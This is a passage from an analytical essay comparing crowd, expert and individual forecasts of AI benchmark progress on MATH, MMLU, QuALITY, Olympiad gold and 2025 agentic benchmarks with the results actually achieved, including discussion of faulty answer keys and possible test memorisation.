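| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | +8 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | +5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | +2 |

Steinhardt's breakdown of the gain adds up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3. He attributed the largest part to training the model on its own correct solutions, which is called chain-of-thought distillation. Lightman and colleagues had used this training only to make the model write each step of its working on a separate line. But Steinhardt pointed to an earlier paper in which similar training had raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 74% to 82%.

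The 8 points are what was left after Steinhardt had estimated everything else. Nobody tested the model with and without each ingredient, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Other measurements suggest that GPT-4 itself accounted for more of the gain. With one answer per problem, the largest Minerva had scored 33.6%. Google tested the public version of GPT-4 in November 2023 and got 52.9%, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on its own new models. That is a gain of 19 points without OpenAI's extra mathematical training, compared with the 11 that Steinhardt assigned to GPT-4's size, balance and data. The comparison is rough, because the public GPT-4 had received further training and other researchers measured it at only 42.2%.

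Steinhardt thought his reasoning had been "good but not great". He had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more text too. He had also assumed that each new system would be at least as good as Minerva in every respect, but OpenAI used far less mathematical text. He had thought of improvements to chain-of-thought reasoning mostly as better prompts, but the gain seems to have come from training. His forecast was good partly because these errors offset one another. He concluded that forecasters should allow for sources of progress they haven't listed, including tricks that companies don't report.

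### The disputed MATH scores

Lightman and colleagues also reported a score of 78.2%, which didn't count. To get it, they hired people to mark each step of the model's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and used about 800,000 of these marks to train a second model to estimate the probability that each step is right. The system multiplies these probabilities to score each solution, then submits the highest-scoring one out of as many as 1,860.

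The researchers feared that the second model would fit MATH's training set too closely, because it has only 7,500 problems. They therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. This change disqualified the result under the forecasting question's rules. The result was still a fair measure of what the system could do, since the researchers had not trained it on those 500 problems. The extra 4,500 problems may have helped, but they were of the same kind as the 7,500 that anyone could use.

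If the higher score had counted, it would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. His median forecast and the Metaculus crowd's would have been four or five points too low instead of three or four too high. Hypermind's error on MATH would have grown from 5.5 points to 14.

The last median for June 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%. The crowd was further from the official result than it had been a year earlier, and the result fell just below the middle half of its distribution. Both scores were public by then, and the median lies between them, so the crowd may have expected the higher one to count. For MMLU, the last median for June 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, but GPT-4's score of 86.4% had been public for more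 than three months.

The argument over code was about a later and higher score of 84.3%, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems*. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write Python programs, run them and read the output. In their comparison, this version scored 69.7% and GPT-4 without code scored 42.2%. They reached 84.3% by having the model check its answer with another program and try again if the check failed, and by sampling several solutions to each problem and taking a vote that gave verified answers more weight.

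Code helped the model correct its work as well as calculate. When Zhou and colleagues let the model use code once per problem, it scored 6.9 points higher than when they forbade code. Accuracy improved again when it could run code repeatedly, because it could change its approach after an error or an implausible result.

Some readers were not persuaded by the objection that such programs replace problem-solving with brute-force search. One argued that the distinction between model and tool is artificial, since the calculator runs on the same hardware and a model could in principle contain its own calculator. The reply was that a brain is also a computing machine, and an exam that bans calculators still allows mental arithmetic. Another thought tools should count because nobody will be able to stop AI systems from using them in practice.

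Both sides have a point, and they want to measure different things. The score without tools is the right one to compare with the human scores of 40% and 90%, because those students had no calculators. The score with tools is the right one for judging what an AI system can do for its users. The person who objected to code on MATH did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on permit them.

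Whether models could use code made a large difference to how the forecasts compared with the results. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 83%. The best score with code allowed passed that level ten months early.

### The record from 2023 to 2025

The main scores that laboratories and other researchers reported over these years are below. "Subset" marks MATH results on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside, which became a separate test called MATH-500.

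| Published | System | MMLU | MATH | How it answered on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 42.2% to 52.9%, in others' tests | One answer |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 with extra mathematical training | – | 69.6% (subset) | Majority vote |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | – | 84.3% | Code, checking and a weighted vote |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 53.2% | One answer |
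| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 87.2% | 76.6% | One answer |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 90.8% or 92.3% | 85.5% (subset) | One answer |
| September 2024 | o1 | 90.8% or 91.8% | 94.8% or 96.4% (subset) | One answer |
| April 2025 | o3, high setting | 93.3% | 98.1% (subset) | One answer |
| April 2025 | o4-mini, high setting | 90.3% | 98.2% (subset) | One answer |

The GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini figures come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test programs and results. OpenAI notes there that it switched to the 500-problem subset with o1, its first reasoning model. The subset is a random sample with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty, so its scores should match full-test scores on average. But they are noisier, with a standard error of about 2 points for a score near 70%, compared with 0.6 on the full test. The official result for June 2023 has this uncertainty too.

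Differences in prompting and grading can be much larger. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives GPT-4o a score of 60.3% on MATH. OpenAI's other table gives the same model, or a closely related one, between 68.5% and 76.6%, depending on the version. The announcement also gives o1-preview a higher MMLU score than the full o1, 92.3% against 90.8%, while the other table gives o1-preview 90.8%. Perhaps somebody swapped two columns. A forecast error of a few points can be smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same model.

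Gemini Ultra's MMLU score depended heavily on the prompting method. Google had the model write out 32 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it took the model's most likely answer without any written reasoning. This produced 90.04%, the first score above the estimated expert level of 89.8%. With the standard five-example prompt used for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4's 86.4%. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate part of MMLU, but the rules of Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* exclude only models specifically trained on MMLU data, so the score probably qualified.

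The MMLU record as of June 2024 was at least 90.04%. The Metaculus forecast for that month was 88% when made in July 2022 and 90.2% when made in August 2023, so both were close.

The best MATH score as of June 2024 is less clear. Metaculus' median forecast for that date, as of August 2023, was 88.9%. GPT-4o, the best general model in OpenAI's table, scored 76.6% with one answer per problem. But the rules allowed systems that generate many answers and choose among them, so GPT-4o's score is a lower bound on the record. Metaculus forecasters later raised their median to 91.1%, apparently for the same date, which suggests that 88.9% was about right or slightly low. GPT-4o's score was already 45 points above the 31% that Hypermind forecasters had expected in 2021.

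Reasoning models then scored close to the maximum on MATH. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 94.8% in September 2024, and this was the best score on record at the end of that year, when Metaculus settled its separate question about MATH. Google's best reported score for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 86.5%, according to *HARP* (2024), a paper that introduced a harder set of competition problems.

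By June 2025, the best MATH score in OpenAI's table was 98.2%. The 2021 crowd forecast was 52%. The July 2022 Metaculus forecast was closer, at 88%, but still about 10 points too low.

The crowd's MMLU forecast for June 2025 was very accurate. In July 2022, when the record was 67.5%, the median forecast was 93%. This struck Steinhardt because it meant a single model would match experts across a wide range of subjects. Nearly three years later, o3 scored 93.3%. After GPT-4 came out, one reader had defended the forecast by plotting the share of questions that models got wrong against the computing power used to train them. The trend implied that a model would need about 41 times as much training compute as GPT-4 to reach 93%, which seemed feasible by 2025. The estimate was rough because the reader's figure for GPT-4 rested partly on a leak.

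### Wrong answers in the key

A perfect test-taker would score below 100% on MMLU because some answers in its key are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts found errors in more than 9% of them. Adjusted for the different sizes of the subjects, the estimated error rate for all of MMLU is 6.49%.

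Some faults are in the question. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which does not appear, and many professional law questions assume American law without specifying it. Other questions have two correct options or none. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing. In the remaining cases, the answer key marks the wrong option.

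Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions the experts checked. On one of them, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Models' scores in this subject are a poor measure of what they know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology as a whole and 91% on the sound questions. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions.

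With an error rate of 6.49%, a model that knew everything could still score above 93.5% on MMLU, because its answers can match a faulty key. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as it would by guessing, it would score about 95%. The match rate seems to be higher in virology, where Claude's two scores imply that it matched the key on a little over a third of the faulty questions. That rate across all of MMLU would put the maximum score near 96%. Some matches occur because an unclear question can still have a sensible answer in the key, but others may come from memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, several models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the answers in training.

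The best MMLU scores of 2025 were therefore within two or three points of the highest score a model could get without memorising errors in the answer key. On the 500-problem MATH subset, a score of 98.2% means that 9 answers were marked wrong, so nearly all the stored answers must be correct, unless the models had memorised the mistakes.

Memorisation could also have raised the MATH scores. People discuss the test problems online, and Lightman and colleagues could remove only the copies that their text-matching found. They saw no clear signs that their model had memorised solutions. It often needed many attempts to find a correct one, which would be odd if it had memorised them. On 84 problems from American competitions too new to be in its training data, the majority vote scored 32.8%, compared with 69.6% on MATH. The new problems may have been harder than the average MATH problem, so the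 gap is not good evidence of memorisation.

OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that MATH no longer separated the best models, and turned to the AIME, a harder competition for American high-school students. On the 2024 AIME exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. *HARP* also shows that a model with a high MATH score can do much worse on harder problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5% on MATH, but 58.1% on HARP overall and 9.6% at its hardest level. In July 2025 OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table of MATH and MMLU results.

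### Did the forecasters learn, or did the scores run out of room?

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a high forecast can be only slightly too low. A forecast of 93% on MMLU, for example, can be at most 7 points too low. The 2021 crowd's last MATH forecast was 52%, which left room for a much larger error, and it was about 46 points too low.

The June 2023 results are the best evidence that forecasters had learned, because the MATH record was still 30 points below the maximum and the MMLU record about 9 points below its practical limit. One way to compare the forecasts is by the share of the actual gain that each anticipated. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected 6 of the 43 points that MATH gained by June 2022, or 13%. For the following year, Steinhardt expected 118% of the gain on MATH and 77% of the gain on MMLU, while Metaculus expected 123% and about 82%. These percentages don't depend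 on the higher starting point that Minerva provided, and they are far closer to 100% than the first round's.

Hypermind's figures were 72% on MATH and 26% on MMLU. Its participants had seen the same failure and the same new models, but their forecasts improved only slightly on MMLU, compared with a large improvement on MATH, where the first error had been very large. They may have treated MATH as a special case and missed the more general lesson about language models. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated results on both benchmarks, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

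The Metaculus crowd may have learned, or it may have been better all along. It is hard to tell, because there is no comparable Metaculus forecast from 2021 for June 2022. The evidence that Steinhardt learned is clearer. In 2021 he was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, but a year later he gave a median forecast of 73% for 2023 and explained how he reached it.

Luck also played a part. Both 2023 records relied on GPT-4, so they are not fully independent tests. OpenAI published its MATH result only a month before the deadline. Zhou and colleagues, who leave that result out of their comparison, give 53.9% as the best previous score. Without OpenAI's paper, the official result might have been close to 53.9%, just below Steinhardt's 10th percentile, and his forecast would have looked much too optimistic.

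The longer forecasts had mixed results. In 2022 the Metaculus crowd forecast 93% on MMLU for 2025, which showed foresight because it meant predicting that models would come close to the ceiling. Its 88% forecast for MATH was nearly as good in percentage points, but it implied that the best system would fail on 12 problems in a hundred, and the system failed on fewer than 2. In log-odds the error was about 2.0, slightly more than the Hypermind crowd's well-known error of 1.94 in June 2022. That comparison makes the Metaculus forecast look worse than it was, because the forecast covered three years instead of nine months and log-odds exaggerate differences so close to 100%. Still, the crowd had again expected too little progress in mathematics, and the error was only 10 points largely because MATH contained no harder problems.

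## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

While Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind were making their forecasts in the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on geopolitical forecasting produced the idea of a superforecaster, co-founded the institute. Most of the questions were about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but a few were about AI benchmarks. Superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance that scores on each of MATH and MMLU would be as high as they turned out to be, while domain experts gave a 21% chance for MATH and 25% for MMLU.

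### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses these figures, probably by mistake, since other summaries agree with the institute.

The 80 experts came from several fields, and only some of them knew much about AI. Some questions had very few answers from AI experts. For example, only five AI experts predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions had similar numbers, one or two people could have moved the experts' median a good deal.

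Participants first forecast alone, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated the questions and forecast again. Forecasting closed on 31 October.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for arguments that would change people's views in the right direction. Hypermind's contest didn't give people this incentive to share their arguments.

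Participants put varying amounts of effort into the discussions. One thought hard about the first round but lost interest when nobody in the group started a conversation. Another sometimes found the tournament tedious and kept going partly out of commitment and partly for the money.

### QuALITY, the third benchmark

Participants in the tournament forecast results on QuALITY as well as MATH and MMLU. QuALITY tests whether a model can understand a long text. Each question has four options and is about a story or article that averages about 5,000 tokens, which was more than typical models could process at once when the test came out in late 2021. The question writers had read the whole text, and about half of the questions are too hard for someone who only has time to skim it. The first models tested answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for people.

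### From percentiles to a probability

For questions like these, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the public collection of the tournament's data and code. An analyst can use these percentiles to estimate how likely a forecaster thought a particular result was.

Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark is 87% and their 95th is 95%. They have put 20% of their probability between those scores. If it is spread evenly, a result of 89%, a quarter of the way along, is at the 80th percentile, so the forecaster gave a 20% chance to a score of 89% or more. A result of 97% is above the 95th percentile, so the forecaster gave a score that high less than a 5% chance. A more exact figure would require an assumption about the shape of the tail.

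The institute reports the probability that each group gave to "the achieved outcomes". This presumably means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of exactly that score would be far smaller. A higher probability does not always mean a better forecast, because a forecaster whose median was exactly right would get 50%, while one who was certain of a perfect score on every test would get 100%.

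| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Percentile of the outcome, superforecasters | Percentile of the outcome, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 92.8 | 75.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 79.9 | 56.5 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | – | – |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | – | – |

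Progress was faster than both groups expected on all four questions, though the experts were close on QuALITY. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

The three benchmark results are stronger evidence against the superforecasters' calibration than against the experts'. If the questions were independent, all three results would fall at least as high in a well-calibrated group's distributions as the QuALITY result did in the superforecasters' about one time in 120. The same calculation for the experts gives one in 12. The scores are not independent, so the true chances are higher. If the three always moved together, the superforecasters' figure would be about one in five.

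### The date and the medians

Sources disagree about the dates these forecasts were for. In 2023, Steinhardt compared them with his own forecasts and wrote that the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described them as forecasts of scores by June 2025.

The probabilities fit the scores of mid-2024 better than those of June 2025. For MATH in 2024, the experts' median forecast was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The best score by June 2025 was 98.2%. If that were the outcome, the experts' probability should have been below 5%, but it was 21.4%. On a bell curve with the same median and 95th percentile, 21.4% corresponds to a score of about 87%, which is a plausible record for mid-2024. For MMLU, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 90%, and they gave the outcome a 7.2% chance. That fits Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, the best known score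 in mid-2024, better than o3's 93.3% a year later.

This check is rough because the institute may have combined the individual forecasts differently. But if the mid-2024 record on MATH was about 87%, the experts' median forecast was only about 7 points too low.

Steinhardt did his comparison in August 2023, before the 2024 results were known, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts in their place. These were made with an extra year of information. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should have about a 5% chance of being too low.

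| Forecast for 2024 | MATH median | MATH 95th percentile | Metaculus' chance of a higher MATH score | Metaculus' chance of an MMLU score above the group's 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Below 80% | Between 89% and 95% | 25% | 50% |
| Domain experts | 80% | 95% | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 80.7% | 97.5% | 7% | – |

The superforecasters' MATH figures are inferred from Steinhardt's comparisons. The experts' median was almost the same as Steinhardt's, but they assigned too little probability to a very high score. Steinhardt attributed this difference to having practised calibration more than they had. He ranked himself and Metaculus above the experts, followed by the superforecasters and then Hypermind's crowd.

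At least one Metaculus forecast was too high rather than too low. Lifland's question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) concerned the harder half of QuALITY. The crowd's forecast for the start of 2025 was 80.6, but the result was 69.7. SAT-style scoring subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so for a model that answers every question, the forecast was equivalent to about 85% of answers correct, and the result to 77%. The result may be a poor measure of what the best models of 2024 could do, because few developers were still reporting QuALITY scores by then.

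### How the MATH forecasts moved after Minerva

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. The median date of these forecasts was in July 2022, and Google had announced Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June. Anyone who knew about Minerva would have had to believe there was only a 5% chance of gaining another 5 points in two years. More likely, most of the superforecasters had not heard of it or had run out of time to look. The record passed 55% within a year.

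By the final stage (median date in October), their 95th percentile had risen by at least 34 points. By then, at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's account of the 2021 Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggested that this early gap between the groups may partly reflect the experts having heard about Minerva in time. He still thought that the superforecasters' first answers showed poor intuitions about the field. That seems a little harsh on anyone who believed the record was 6.9%. The Hypermind crowd had started from the same record, and its median forecast for June 2024 was 31%.

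The final forecasts were still too low, so the new information and the discussion corrected only part of the error. Discussion did not always raise forecasts. On a question about AI computing in 2030, the experts started far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts a lot, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI probably spent about $60 million on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

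### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, each worth seven points. They must write full proofs, whereas on MATH a correct final answer is enough. The score needed for gold varies, but contestants usually need five complete solutions and sometimes only four.

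Participants in the tournament forecast when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median domain expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The superforecasters had put the probability of a gold medal by then at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

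OpenAI said that it tested its model under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison quotes the statement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI also described the model as a general reasoning model that used no methods specific to the Olympiad.

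#### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two AI alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already disagreed about the same event while looking for a prediction that would distinguish their views of how AI would develop. In November 2021 Christiano, who had attended the Olympiad in 2008, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 4%.

He then went through ten past contests, imagining what a very impressive theorem-proving program could do. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in four and achievable in two. He had forgotten how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept his estimate that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky, who had done less research, said at least 16%.

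Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out a bet for credibility, which he measured with a base-2 logarithmic score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because both thought gold was unlikely, so a gold medal would be stronger evidence about whose view was more accurate.

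Christiano also wrote that if a gold medal were won, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40% and take the result as a sign that his error bars were too narrow. A silver or bronze would not change his views, since he thought those much more likely.

Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither of the winning systems solved the hardest problem of 2025.

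Most of the forecasters who explained their numbers had a different route to gold in mind. Christiano mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy set of problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition explained how this could happen. Many geometry problems reduce to systems of polynomial equations, which a program can solve, so a contest with two of them would yield 14 points. An easy combinatorics problem and a medium problem in algebra or number theory would bring the total to 28, enough for gold in some years. Christiano thought Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024 matched his expectations well. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea, but an OpenAI language model won gold in 2025.

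Before the 2025 contest, Christiano reviewed his forecast in a comment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how difficult tasks in his own field were. He had also kept his final figure down because he wanted to stay consistent with his first answer. But he thought the larger reason his forecast was too low was that public progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

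#### Manifold and Metaculus

Christiano's comment appeared on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the outcome of the bet. Soon after the market opened in early 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. That trader thought the bet was a bargain but disliked tying up money for years, so the price may have been a poor guide to what people believed. The price later rose above 80%, and at one point before the contest it was 45%. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market then resolved as yes.

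In November 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Their question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), remained open after July 2025 because it requires an open-source system, and it did not resolve that year. The estimated date was later August 2026. One forecaster guessed in 2021 that most participants had overlooked the open-source condition and would have given later dates if they had noticed it. The 8% may therefore have been close to their forecast for any AI, open-source or not.

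| Forecast | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2021 | About 8%, for an open-source system |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% |
| Manifold | Early 2022 | 40%, after falling from 58% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | By October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | By October 2022 | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the lowest probability even though they were among the last to forecast. By then Minerva was public and an OpenAI theorem prover had solved two Olympiad problems. The experts' 8.6% was in line with Christiano and Metaculus, so it was an ordinary view for the time. Manifold's traders did best on this question, but a single yes-or-no outcome is too little evidence that they were better forecasters.

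People who had followed the field until 2025 had less reason to be surprised. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems in elite school competitions. The 2025 contest had five problems in that range and one exceptionally difficult problem, so winning gold mostly required reliability on the easier ones. On this view, winning gold was a small step from what models could do in early 2025. It was still a very large step from what they could do in 2022, when the tournament's participants made their forecasts. The mix of problems may have affected the exact year in which AI won gold, but it can't explain why the median forecast was ten years too late.

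### Accuracy on all 38 questions

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's best-known findings about accuracy are based on all 38, and some of them don't hold for the AI questions alone.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and chance could explain the gap. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

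The experts' lead on AI therefore did not make them better overall. Climate technology offers one reason.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the result, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there it made their forecasts more accurate. Some of their advantage on the AI benchmarks may therefore come from general optimism about the technologies they work on rather than insight into language models, but there are too few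 questions to tell.

### The comparison with simple algorithms

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either algorithm over the 38 questions. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, "no change" is almost always the right forecast for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon by 2024, and a careful person who gives that event a 1% chance scores slightly worse than the algorithm.

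The MMLU record rose from 67.5% in the summer of 2022 to at least 90.0% two years later, so a forecast of no change would have been at least 22.5 points too low. Both groups of forecasters did better than that. The experts gave a 25% chance that the score would be at least as high as it was.

A straight-line trend would have done better on MMLU but would still have missed. At the pace Steinhardt calculated in July 2022, 1.2 points a month, the record would have reached 96% by June 2024, about 6 points above the best known score. On MATH, his figure of 2.9 points a month would have put the record above 100% before the end of 2023. A trend forecast for a benchmark scored in percent needs at least a ceiling, and its accuracy depends on the curve the forecaster picks. The tournament's result is therefore not direct evidence that extrapolation would have beaten people on AI benchmarks.

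The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median can't remove an error that most of the group shares. On MATH and MMLU, most superforecasters seem to have erred in the same direction, so a larger group of similar people would probably have been wrong too.

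### Accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help to show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. In the tournament's first results, published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of debate did little to bring their forecasts closer.

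The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks, and none was statistically significant. People who worried a lot about extinction were about as accurate on short-run questions as people who worried little.

This finding also covers all the resolved questions. On AI alone, the experts were less wrong and also more worried, but this is weak evidence that their fears deserve more weight. The comparison involves four overlapping questions and perhaps only a handful of AI experts, and someone can forecast an MMLU score well without having any view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

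The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and some of them relate more directly to the disagreement. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while AI experts gave 9%.

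## The AI Digest survey of 2025 benchmark scores

The AI Digest survey was the first large test of benchmark forecasts after reasoning models appeared. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. One of the two accurate medians, for FrontierMath, was partly a coincidence, because it combines forecasts made before and after a sudden jump in the score.

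### The respondents

AI Digest ran the survey with AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Lifland, the best-documented participant in the 2021 Hypermind contest, helped organise it. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he also chose the scoring method and decided how to settle the questions, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

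AI Digest reached most of the 421 respondents online, and few of them had more than five years' experience in AI. A few well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of the researchers' followers may have taken the survey too. The respondents' median date for human-level AI, meaning AI that can outdo human workers at every task, was 2030. Epoch AI reports that 90% expected it by 2040 and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

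The AI Digest respondents are not comparable with the earlier crowds. Hypermind paid its participants, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited superforecasters for their forecasting records. AI Digest's respondents volunteered, and many already expected fast progress. They also forecast only about a year ahead, whereas the tournament's benchmark questions covered roughly two years or more. Even if they did better than the superforecasters of 2022, that wouldn't show that forecasters in general had improved, because optimists do well when progress is fast and one year is easier to predict than two.

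### The five tests and the results

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | The same in log-odds | Share of the gain that the median anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | – | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 | 57% |
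| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 | 98% |

RE-Bench comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or making code for a graphics chip run faster. The model gets working code and tries to improve it. METR gives the starting code a score of 0 and an expert's reference solution a score of 1, so a solution better than the reference scores above 1. With eight hours per task, the median human expert scored 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best.

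The median forecast of 1.1 therefore meant that AI would go from slightly below the median expert to near the top of the human range within a year. The result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks either might have scored higher, so the forecast is probably less accurate than it looks. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, perhaps because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

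SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 problems taken from real bug reports and requests about Python software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's automated tests then succeed. OpenAI had paid programmers to check the problems and remove faulty ones. The score rose from the starting 55% to 62% during December 2024.

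Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses deliberately placed in computer programs. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. The model has to complete each task without hints about the intermediate steps. The 82% result is from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, points out on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had not set up the remaining task. The full score would have been 80% if the model had failed that task and 82.5% if it had solved it.

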